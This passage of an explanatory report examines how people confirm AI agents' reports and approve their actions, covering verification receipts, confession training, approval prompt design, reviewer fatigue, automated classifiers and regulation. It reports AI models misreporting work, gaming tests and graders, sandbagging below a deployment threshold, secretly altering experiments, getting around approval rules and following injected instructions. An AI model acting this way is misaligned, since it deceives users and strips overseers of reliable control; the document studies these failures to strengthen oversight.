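These figures can't show that the user's affirmation caused the chatbot's claims, because both kinds of message are likely to become more common when a conversation turns to consciousness, whoever raised the subject. Many of the users came from a support group, and Moore and colleagues left out logs with no evidence of delusions. Treating a chatbot as sentient was one of the things they counted as evidence, so it is less surprising that every remaining user did it. The study had no comparison group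 of healthy users, and nobody examined the 19 people to make a diagnosis. The model's classifications matched the researchers' own in 77.9 per cent of a sample of messages. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so current chatbots may make such claims more or less often.

A larger collection, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), contains 185 first-hand and second-hand reports and rates delusions as present in 102. Like the chat logs, these reports describe people who had already come to harm, so they can't show how often chatbot use leads to delusions.

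Clinical case reports provide more medical detail, but they mostly describe the reverse, in which the chatbot affirms the user's beliefs. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had exchanged thousands of messages with it over three months, but by the time she reached hospital she also had a fever and had not been sleeping at all. In both cases something other than the chatbot could have caused the illness, and heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom as well as a cause.

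Researchers who propose explanations are cautious for the same reason. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements, but they call this mechanism provisional. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses "AI psychosis" only as a descriptive label and makes no causal claim.

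The cause of a user's delusions matters less for this check than for treatment. Whether the illness or the chatbot's influence came first, the user's agreement is no evidence that the chatbot's report is true. A delusional user may also be unwilling to stop the system. Many people in Moore and colleagues' study feared that their chatbot would be erased, and some devised rituals and coded messages to preserve its memory between sessions. If that chatbot reported a fault and asked whether to shut down, they would have a strong reason to tell it to continue.

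## Improving the report and the question

No prompt will make someone with a delusion about a chatbot a sound judge of it. But most of the people who approved dangerous commands in the experiments presumably had no such delusion, and their prompts gave them little information to judge by. Developers can keep the person in the check and improve both the report they read and the question they answer.

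### Reports tied to records

A language model can write "all the tests passed" whether or not any tests ran. To prevent overclaiming, a developer can have ordinary software supply the facts. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the agent issues a signed receipt each time the agent uses a tool. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and a digital fingerprint of the input and output. If the agent reports five results and the receipt shows three, a program can flag the mismatch. Because every use produces exactly one receipt, the program can also catch an action that the agent invented or left out of its report. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) ties each claim to an exact quotation from the record, so a reader can go straight to the relevant line.

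Checking against such receipts would show that Claude Sonnet 5's claim to have read all 240 proof files was false, because it had opened only one. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) can mechanically check whether an agent used a tool, in what order events happened and whether a file exists. That covers a claim like "the migration script ran". Claims that need interpretation, such as "the migration is safe", are harder to settle, and the system sends them to a separate checker.

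Even a complete list of commands shares a weakness with the indicator lamp at Three Mile Island, because it shows what the agent ordered and not what happened. A direct check of the result is better evidence, such as a comparison of the old and new text of an edited document, or the version number of the software on the live server of a repaired website.

The agent's log may also be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a signed log passes the test for tampering and records three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable". For another email, the records of the agent, the server and the gateway all matched, which is much stronger evidence because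 the three were written separately. The paper also says that a logged confirmation from the user shows only that the interface recorded one under the user's account.

Software that assembles a report needs a way to mark a claim as unsettled. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) sets out rules that stop missing evidence from silently turning into a positive conclusion. Under such rules, an approval prompt would display "not checked" where the agent might otherwise have written nothing.

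A simpler approach is to tell the agent to check itself. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling the agent to compare each claim with a tool result before reporting progress, and to state openly what it has not verified. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its tests, but gives no figures. Smyth and colleagues asked the same model to report how it had scoped its reviews, and its reports were still misleading in about three-quarters of its incomplete runs. They did not tell it to compare each claim with the record, so Anthropic's stricter instruction might have worked better.

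### True evidence for the wrong claim

A report can cite a real test result and still be wrong about what the result establishes. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from the website framework Django. Programs often hold text briefly before sending it on, and a "flush" command sends it immediately. In one part of Django, this command had no effect. The model Qwen3-Coder left the command broken and instead made the program flush every time it wrote.

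The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The writing had triggered one, so the test passed. The repair also made the program crash with any output that could accept text but not a flush. A person who opened the log would have found a genuine pass on the right test for the right version.

Gao also gave two models records of test runs, some complete and some with parts missing, and asked for a verdict and an account of the evidence. The models were asked for 128 outputs and delivered 122 verdicts, all of them correct. But only 95 outputs also got the facts right and stayed within what the records supported. Sixteen misreported facts and eleven others claimed too much. A correct verdict can therefore come with a misleading explanation, which matters if the person relies on the explanation to decide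 what else is safe.

Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should include the version it concerns, the test conditions, the supporting record, and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent cut a code checker's output to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied," and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. If the line had appeared beside the claim, a reader could have seen that the checker had run, but not whether it had found errors. A faithful report on the plugin that hung after a successful test would have stated that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a simulated program and that nobody had tried it with the real one.

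Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports lead people to decide differently. They also warn that an agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims may learn to leave things out or hedge everything. Their detector could check a report before anyone reads it, but about 9 per cent of its flags were wrong. In one case it flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, although such installations normally create one.

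People with little time should probably focus on checking reports that say all is well. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. These numbers are small, and Replit's agent once made a situation look worse than it was, but the results suggest that such admissions can usually be believed.

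### A second output that earns reward only for honesty

Records cannot settle whether an agent took a shortcut that it knew the user would reject. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how to train a model to admit doing so. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a "confession", which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments. A separate model grades the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits cheating keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns another for honesty.

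The grading model can make mistakes, so the method depends on honesty being the easier way to a high score. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hard programming task. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader with a fake one. Faking it then earns more on the main task. A lie in the confession might also fool the grader half the time, but a model that has cheated can show the grader how it did so. If the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more than denying it.

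OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak grader. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that did not have that many words. As training went on, the grader became worse at detecting these failures from the letters, but the model's confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak grader scored them. By the end, the model admitted nearly all its failures.

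OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4 per cent for a version of GPT-5 Thinking across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It defines this rate as the chance that the model breaks an instruction and then does not confess, so the rate depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. A rate of 4.4 per cent would mean that the model confessed to about 91 per cent of its violations if it broke instructions in half of all cases, but only 56 per cent if it did so in a tenth of them.

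Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its own mistake. This seriously limits the check on reported states, because an agent cannot confess that a repair failed if it wrongly judges that the repair works. Many of the overconfident agents in Kaddour and colleagues' tests seemed to make this error.

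Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Training made the model much more likely to admit that it had failed an objective, rather than just express uncertainty, when it had misbehaved, but changed little when it had behaved well. The admissions got worse on one test, which told the model that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. It often confessed to submitting wrong answers without admitting that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer the questions in a confession honestly without volunteering problems nobody asked about.

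*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the method works less well when the model denies a problem, because verifying the denial is as hard as checking the answer itself. It accepts that confessions can reveal things people would miss, but only while models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected. So a confession that reports no problems, like any other all-clear, is a weak reason to continue.

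A confession also comes after the act. A developer could still use one to stop a deletion by requesting it when the agent asks for permission, but OpenAI did not test this. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, instead trained agents to call a reporting tool at the moment they misbehave, which software could treat as a stop signal. After this training, GPT-4.1 secretly did something harmful and escaped detection in 6 per cent of cases, down from 56 per cent, with almost no false alarms. The agents learned to report deliberate misbehaviour, but nothing in the results suggests that they would also report an honest mistake.

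### Consequences instead of commands

Even an accurate prompt may omit what matters about an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor, the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

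The paper's alternative prompt quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and adds that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows". It links this statement to the events that support it. A program generates the text from its record of the agent's actions, never from the agent's account of them. The prompt does not label the request a violation, so the person still has to judge it.

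Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four kinds of prompt. Half of the requests were dangerous.

| What the prompt showed | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
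| Details, the user's restriction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence lowered dangerous approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this effect is uncertain, with a plausible range from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests with either arrangement.

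The accuracy of the statement about consequences also depends on the program that produces it. In a separate test with 120 violations, the program flagged 107, missed seven and gave no verdict on six. Participants never saw a wrong statement, so the study does not show whether people would notice one. The paper cites earlier work in which a better display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

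These prompts were for approving actions, not confirming the agent's state. The same idea applies to confirmation if the prompt includes the consequences of a false report. For example, "The tests passed" could become "If the payment test is wrong, customers may pay twice," which gives the person a reason to open the log.

### Asking for more than a yes

A person can answer yes to "Did the tests pass?" without looking at anything, but to answer "Which tests failed or did not run?" they have to look or make up an answer. Software can compare the answer with the log and prompt the person again if they differ. Yang and colleagues suggest similar questions for developers who review an agent's work, such as which conditions the test covered and whether the evidence belongs to the version under review. No study appears to have measured how many more faults people catch when they must name a finding.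 The method would fail if the agent's summary already contained the answer, because people could copy it.

Specific questions can also get an agent to disclose more. Anthropic describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed a research experiment, let it appear to have succeeded, and disclosed the change only when asked direct questions about the work.

Another option is to have the person reach a judgment before the system's opinion appears. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of methods that interrupt quick, habitual thinking. The methods came from fields such as medicine and aviation and include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In the experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), cognitive forcing reduced people's over-reliance on an AI system more than explanations of its advice did. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so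 it may be smallest for those least inclined to check. People also tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) likewise notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

For an agent's report, the prompt could show the person the test log and have them judge whether the release is ready before it reveals the agent's view. A disagreement between the two would be a useful reason to halt. But judging first does not fully protect people from deferring later. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study first answered alone, yet still gave up more than a third of their correct answers when the system was wrong. The method is also useless when the person has nothing to examine, as with a chatbot's report on its own internal processing.

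### Putting the question through a neutral channel

The experiments on politeness gave only weak reasons to stop the agent from asking about itself, but there are better reasons to have separate approval software ask instead. The software's question would leave out the agent's confident wording, and confident wording made people more likely to believe answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. If the software returned only "continue" or "halt", the remark "You've done great so far" would never reach the agent and so could not influence its next report.

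Nobody appears to have tested this second benefit. A bare "continue" might make a model less likely to repeat a warning. The agent would also not get any useful information the person had, so the software should let the person send a specific instruction, such as to rerun a particular test.

### One prompt, rewritten

In the earlier example, an agent was moving 40,000 customer records and found 312 missing. A bad prompt might read, "The move went really well and I think everything is in order! Shall I finish up?" Each of the following changes removes a different fault.

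| Change | What the person now sees | Fault it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the assurance with counts from both databases | The old database holds 40,000 records and the new one 39,688 | Overclaiming |
| Test the likely explanation and report what is left | Of the 312 missing records, 290 are duplicates and 22 match nothing | A guess that looks like a finding |
| Quote the instruction and state the consequence | "Move every customer record", and a warning that continuing deletes the only copy of the 22 | "Finish up" hides a permanent deletion |
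| Ask for a finding | A list of the 22 records, and a question about which ones the user is willing to lose | A yes that requires no look |
| Add "I can't tell", which keeps the old database | A way to answer without guessing | Pressure on a tired or unsure person to decide |
| Have the approval software ask, and return only the choice | No "I think" and no praise to live up to | Politeness, and reassurance that changes the agent's next report |

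The result is:

> You asked me to "move every customer record." The old database holds 40,000 records and the new one holds 39,688. Of the 312 missing records, 290 duplicate records in the new database and 22 have no match there. Continuing will delete the only copies of those 22. After opening the list, which of them are you willing to lose?

The user's earlier guess that the missing records were "probably duplicates" was right about 290 of them, but acting on it would have destroyed the other 22. The user is also qualified to answer the new question, because software can establish whether the records match but only the user knows whether any of those customers still matter. A careless user could still tick all 22 without reading the list. The software could record whether they had opened it but not whether they had read it.

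### Whether better prompts are too tiring

The rewritten prompt is more than three times as long as the original, so people who see many prompts might stop reading it and miss the extra facts.

The experiment on consequence-oriented approval partly supports this objection. Compared with a short description, the consequence prompt doubled the median decision time and raised the workload score from 27.3 to 43.0. But people decided about five seconds faster with the consequence prompt than with the log that contained the same facts, so length is not the only thing that makes a prompt slow to use. Anthropic's advice on keeping an agent's messages short applies here. It recommends dropping details that would not change what the reader does next, instead of compressing everything into shorthand.

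Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how often requests are dangerous. Suppose that one request in 100 is dangerous and that people behave as they did in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the consequence prompt would then add about 28 minutes of reading per 100 requests and prevent about 0.3 dangerous approvals. Preventing one dangerous approval would therefore require roughly an hour and a half of extra reading and result in 19 more refusals of harmless requests. That would be well worth it when a company is about to delete its only copy of some customer records, but absurd when an agent is about to list the files in a folder.

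The calculation probably makes the longer prompt look better than it is. Participants made only 12 decisions, and every other request was dangerous, so they had little chance to become habituated. Anthropic's testers, who saw ordinary permission prompts, blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. People might stop reading a detailed prompt just as quickly if it appeared as often, so developers would have to save it for the few decisions that justify half a minute of someone's attention.

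## Acting safely when the answer cannot be trusted

If developers reserve detailed prompts for the few decisions that justify them, most of an agent's actions will run without a human check. This can still be safer overall if people have more attention for the decisions they do check and the system acts sensibly when their answer is missing or worthless.

### How often to ask

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who gets tired. A program called a guard scores each action that a coding agent proposes, lets the low-risk ones run and sends the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests they have handled reaches their capacity. Each further request lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch every dangerous action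 in the first 25 requests, but only one in five from the 65th request onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions, with a deliberately large share of difficult cases.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through at that setting | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
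| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan treats letting a forbidden action run as 50 times as bad as asking a needless question, so if the reviewer never tired, the best policy would be to send them almost everything. But when the reviewer does tire, each extra question also makes them slightly less alert for every later request.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has measured in people who review agents' actions. The simulated reviewer never recovers, because the formula counts every request so far and includes no breaks. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The simulation also ran every action that the guard did not send to the reviewer. If the guard blocked the riskiest of these instead, it could ask fewer questions without letting more dangerous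 actions through.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this for a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the guard sent the reviewer 88 per cent of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26 per cent, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With 250, however, it succeeded about 80 per cent of the time at either rate. An honest agent could have the same effect if it wore out its user by reporting every trivial doubt before a serious warning came.

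Reviewers may also disagree about which actions need human review. Turan had language models label the 125 actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because the models were told to differ, this is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree. The disagreement was also about how much risk is acceptable. Reviewers with different attitudes to risk should still be able to agree on whether the tests passed once they open the log, because that is a question of fact.

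Asking too rarely also causes problems. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise existing agents. Most handled errors by checking the result, tracing the mistake through the agent's history, correcting it and having the agent redo the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked having to confirm only at the end. They could interrupt the agent, but this did not help much because six still did not know when to look.

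If an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of a 30-step task, it has to redo 27 steps when the user checks only at the end, but seven when the user also checks after step 10. Every check takes time even when nothing is wrong, so Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checkpoints where they minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54 per cent less time with intermediate checkpoints than with a single confirmation at the end, and 39 people (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checkpoints.

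Neither figure measures how many faults people caught, and the time saved depends on being able to redo a step. If the agent deletes a database at step 8, a check after step 10 comes too late to prevent it. So an upcoming irreversible step is a better reason to pause for a safety check than the number of steps since the last pause.

### Letting a program review first

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automated review. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run without review. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later, also run without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them.

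The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the tool results mainly because files and web pages can contain hidden instructions. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons about the same material before making a final decision.

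This second look reduced false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. But on 52 real dangerous actions, it raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

The default rules block actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources or bypass review. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work on the code). The agent tries to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user tells the agent to cancel a job, and the agent picks the one with the most similar name, which could belong to someone else.

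In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. This is a particular problem when a user has reassured the agent. In the earlier customer-records example, the classifier would receive the user's "carry on", but neither the agent's warning about the 312 missing records nor the counts behind it. It could easily treat the reassurance as permission to delete the old database. Hiding the agent's words from the classifier protects it from false claims but also discards honest warnings. A developer would need a separate way to deliver those warnings, such as the reporting tool that Lee, Chen and Korbak trained agents to use.

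After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and the user decides what to do. If the agent is running without an interface, there is nobody to ask, so the software ends the process.

The user therefore has to judge the sessions that were hardest for the classifier, even though people were the weaker check in Anthropic's comparison. Users may do better here than the testers did, because a rare prompt after several blocks should attract more attention than the fiftieth routine one. By the time the prompt appears, something has probably gone wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely unless the agent kept retrying much the same harmless action. It would therefore be safer to keep the agent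 halted until someone has looked at the evidence than to let one click release it.

### Matching the check to the stakes

Other developers vary the check with the action. OpenAI's early browser agent, Operator, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for confirmation, or hand over control so that the user can change the details before the action runs. LangChain's toolkit for building agents lets the user approve, edit or reject a proposed action.

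Singapore's governance framework for agents lists four reasons to require approval: a high-stakes decision, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour, or a limit that the user has set. Only unusual behaviour points to a possible fault in the agent, since the other three reasons apply equally to an agent that works perfectly.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for agents in banks and similar firms, and defines each level partly by who or what takes over when the agent can't continue.

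| What the agent does | Who or what takes over |
|---|---|
| Only reads or makes suggestions | Nobody needs to, because a person does the work |
| Helps with single actions when a person asks | The person |
| Carries out several steps, with a person approving every important action | The person |
| Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure | The person, after a handover |
| Acts within fixed limits without approval | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |

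An agent's level of autonomy depends on both its settings and how people respond to its requests. Suppose a bank configures an agent so that a person must approve every important action, but the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex. Hsu and colleagues would classify it as an agent that handles the whole task by itself. They also point out that a well-designed agent with no human approval but a tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person.

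The scheme is still a working draft, but it corrects the common mistake of treating an approval button as proof of low risk. If we judge only by what an agent can do, reading files without supervision is less risky than drafting a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click.

### Checking the person who confirms

A company can test whether a reviewer is really checking by occasionally planting a request they should reject. Hsu and colleagues suggest using harmless but clearly incorrect actions, which software intercepts so that approving them has no effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

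When testing how well a person checks reported states, the company should plant true warnings as well as false all-clears. Someone who catches a fair number of false all-clears but overrides most true warnings could still fail the break-even condition and make the system less safe.

It takes many tests to judge one reviewer. A reviewer who catches 8 out of 10 planted requests could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. If they catch 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 66 and 90 per cent. But 50 planted requests take up attention, and where real faults are rare, the reviewer may start to assume that every strange request is a test. They should therefore have to respond to a test as they would to a real fault, by halting the agent.

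Ordinary approval records are easier to collect, though harder to interpret. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. Mitchell and colleagues would look for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that fail to rise when the agent's work gets more complicated. They also consider it a bad sign if a reviewer no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise.

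Such records are better evidence of carelessness than of care. If a reviewer approves a long test log two seconds after it appears, they can't have read it. If they take ten minutes, they may have read every line or been away from the screen. A reviewer who never rejects a request may have received none that should have been rejected. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse it to judge performance, and that people may adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait before clicking.

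The same records might show when a reviewer has become unfit during a shift, which tired and drunk people often fail to recognize in themselves. Software could compare a reviewer's recent answers to planted tests with their earlier ones, and send requests to a colleague if the answers were getting worse. Response times alone would miss many unfit reviewers, because people can react quickly even when drowsy, as drivers often did. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work, none of which require people to notice their own fatigue.

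Mitchell and colleagues also argue that a person who benefits from an approval should not be the one who gives it. In the customer-records example, the user wanted to finish the job and get to a meeting. A colleague with no stake in the deadline would have had less reason to guess that the missing records were duplicates. The paper draws these ideas from research on automation and related fields. It is a position paper and doesn't test how much the measures would improve people's decisions about agents.

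A careless approval can also do harm after the task is over. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train the next model on them, the training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Planted tests could help, since developers could leave out of the training data any approvals from reviewers who had recently missed several tests.

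### Adding a second person

A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one misses. If two people each catch 60 per cent of false all-clears and their mistakes are unrelated, 16 per cent get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 40 per cent get past both, the same as with one reviewer. Real checks can miss the same cases. Anthropic's testers caught an even smaller share of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed than of dangerous commands overall.

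A second person's independence depends partly on what they hear first. If a nurse preparing a high-risk drug asks a colleague, "That's five milligrams, isn't it?", the colleague may just agree, but might get a different number by working out the dose from the prescription. Similarly, a second person reviewing an agent's report should see the test log before the agent's summary or the first reviewer's answer.

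The company also has to decide what happens when the two people disagree. If either person can halt the agent, false alarms become more common. Two people who each halt 10 per cent of sound runs, independently of each other, would together halt 19 per cent. That rate is acceptable before an agent deletes customer data, but not before it renames a file. If one approval is enough to continue, the agent or an impatient user can keep asking until somebody says yes.

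Software outside the agent's control has to enforce the rule, because an agent may otherwise get around it, as Amazon's Kiro did.

### Safe defaults

A warning that the user giving it can't cancel is one protection against misplaced reassurance. Canada's radiation regulator took a similar approach with the Therac-25 when it asked the manufacturer to replace some pauses with full suspensions. For an AI agent, software could record the warning outside the conversation and keep the agent halted until a new test passes or someone else examines the evidence. If the user wrote "you're fine", that might change what the agent reported next, but it would not lift the halt.

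If most warnings are false, halting at every one causes a lot of needless delay. There is less delay if a warning blocks only actions that could do lasting damage. For example, an agent that suspects it has misread a file format could keep listing the missing records while the software stops it from deleting anything.

Developers can also make a wrong confirmation less harmful by making the action reversible. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely according to how easily someone can undo them. Drafting an email for a person to send is fully reversible, merging code is partly reversible, and releasing a payment is irreversible. Developers can often redesign an action to make it more reversible. Instead of deleting the old customer database, the agent could make it read-only and schedule the deletion for a month later, giving someone time to notice the 22 missing customers.

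Reversibility has limits. An agent that emails private data to the wrong person can't take it back, and keeping an old database for an extra month creates privacy risks. A recovery plan also has to work when someone needs it. Lemkin didn't know that Replit's rollback worked until he tried it. For agents that act without approval, Hsu and colleagues therefore want evidence that the system can halt dangerous actions, limit damage, preserve important data and undo changes.

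A request for confirmation can have a time limit in case nobody answers. If an agent asks at six in the evening whether to delete a database and nobody replies before the limit expires, it should withdraw the request, save its progress and stay halted. It should never treat silence as consent. The limit should be long enough that an engineer the agent wakes at three in the morning can wait until they are alert to answer.

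Halting has to be safe too. An agent that stops halfway through a migration might leave new orders in one database and old ones in another. Developers need to decide in advance where the agent can stop and what it must finish or undo before stopping.

### What a car does when the driver does not respond

Stopping safely is much harder for a car in motorway traffic. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a car with an automated lane-keeping system must do when it needs a driver and none responds. The system controls steering and speed for long periods without further input, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original regulation, which took effect in January 2021 according to United Nations treaty records, limited the system to 60 kilometres an hour. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130.

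The handover works as follows:

1. The system continuously checks itself for failures and checks how far its sensors can detect objects.
2. When it needs the driver, for example because of bad weather, missing lane markings or an approaching exit, it issues a "transition demand", a request to take over.
3. It immediately suspends any built-in display that the driver has been using for something other than driving.
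4. If the driver takes over, they resume manual control.
5. If the driver does not, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can bring it to a stop in its own lane or, if it is able to change lanes, somewhere safer such as the hard shoulder.

A severe failure can trigger the manoeuvre too. The car must also store data about its interactions with the driver, which would help investigators reconstruct a handover that went wrong.

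Two of the regulation's rules would be useful for AI agents. The first lets a car use the system above 60 kilometres an hour only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, presumably because stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. The permitted speed therefore depends on how well the car can stop without help. A developer could similarly let an agent delete production data only after testing that the agent's software can restore it. Under the second rule, nobody can activate the system once it no longer meets the regulation's requirements, however confident the driver is that it will work.

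Regulation 157 deals better with a driver who does nothing than with one who does the wrong thing. A driver can override the system at any time, and moderately drowsy drivers in the takeover experiments responded quickly but drove worse. Even if a car can stop safely while its driver sleeps, it may be in danger if the driver wakes up and grabs the wheel. Unlike a moving car, an agent can usually wait while someone checks whether the answer makes sense.

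### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment, education and migration. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, people must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard what the system produces. A coding agent would not usually count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants might.

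As adopted in 2024, the article adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

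The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. That amendment came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

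Training people to be aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had that kind of training, yet those who received some incorrect recommendations still did worse than those who received only correct ones. The rule on biometric identification goes further by requiring two people to verify the match separately, but it applies to what the system reports about a person's identity, not about its own condition.
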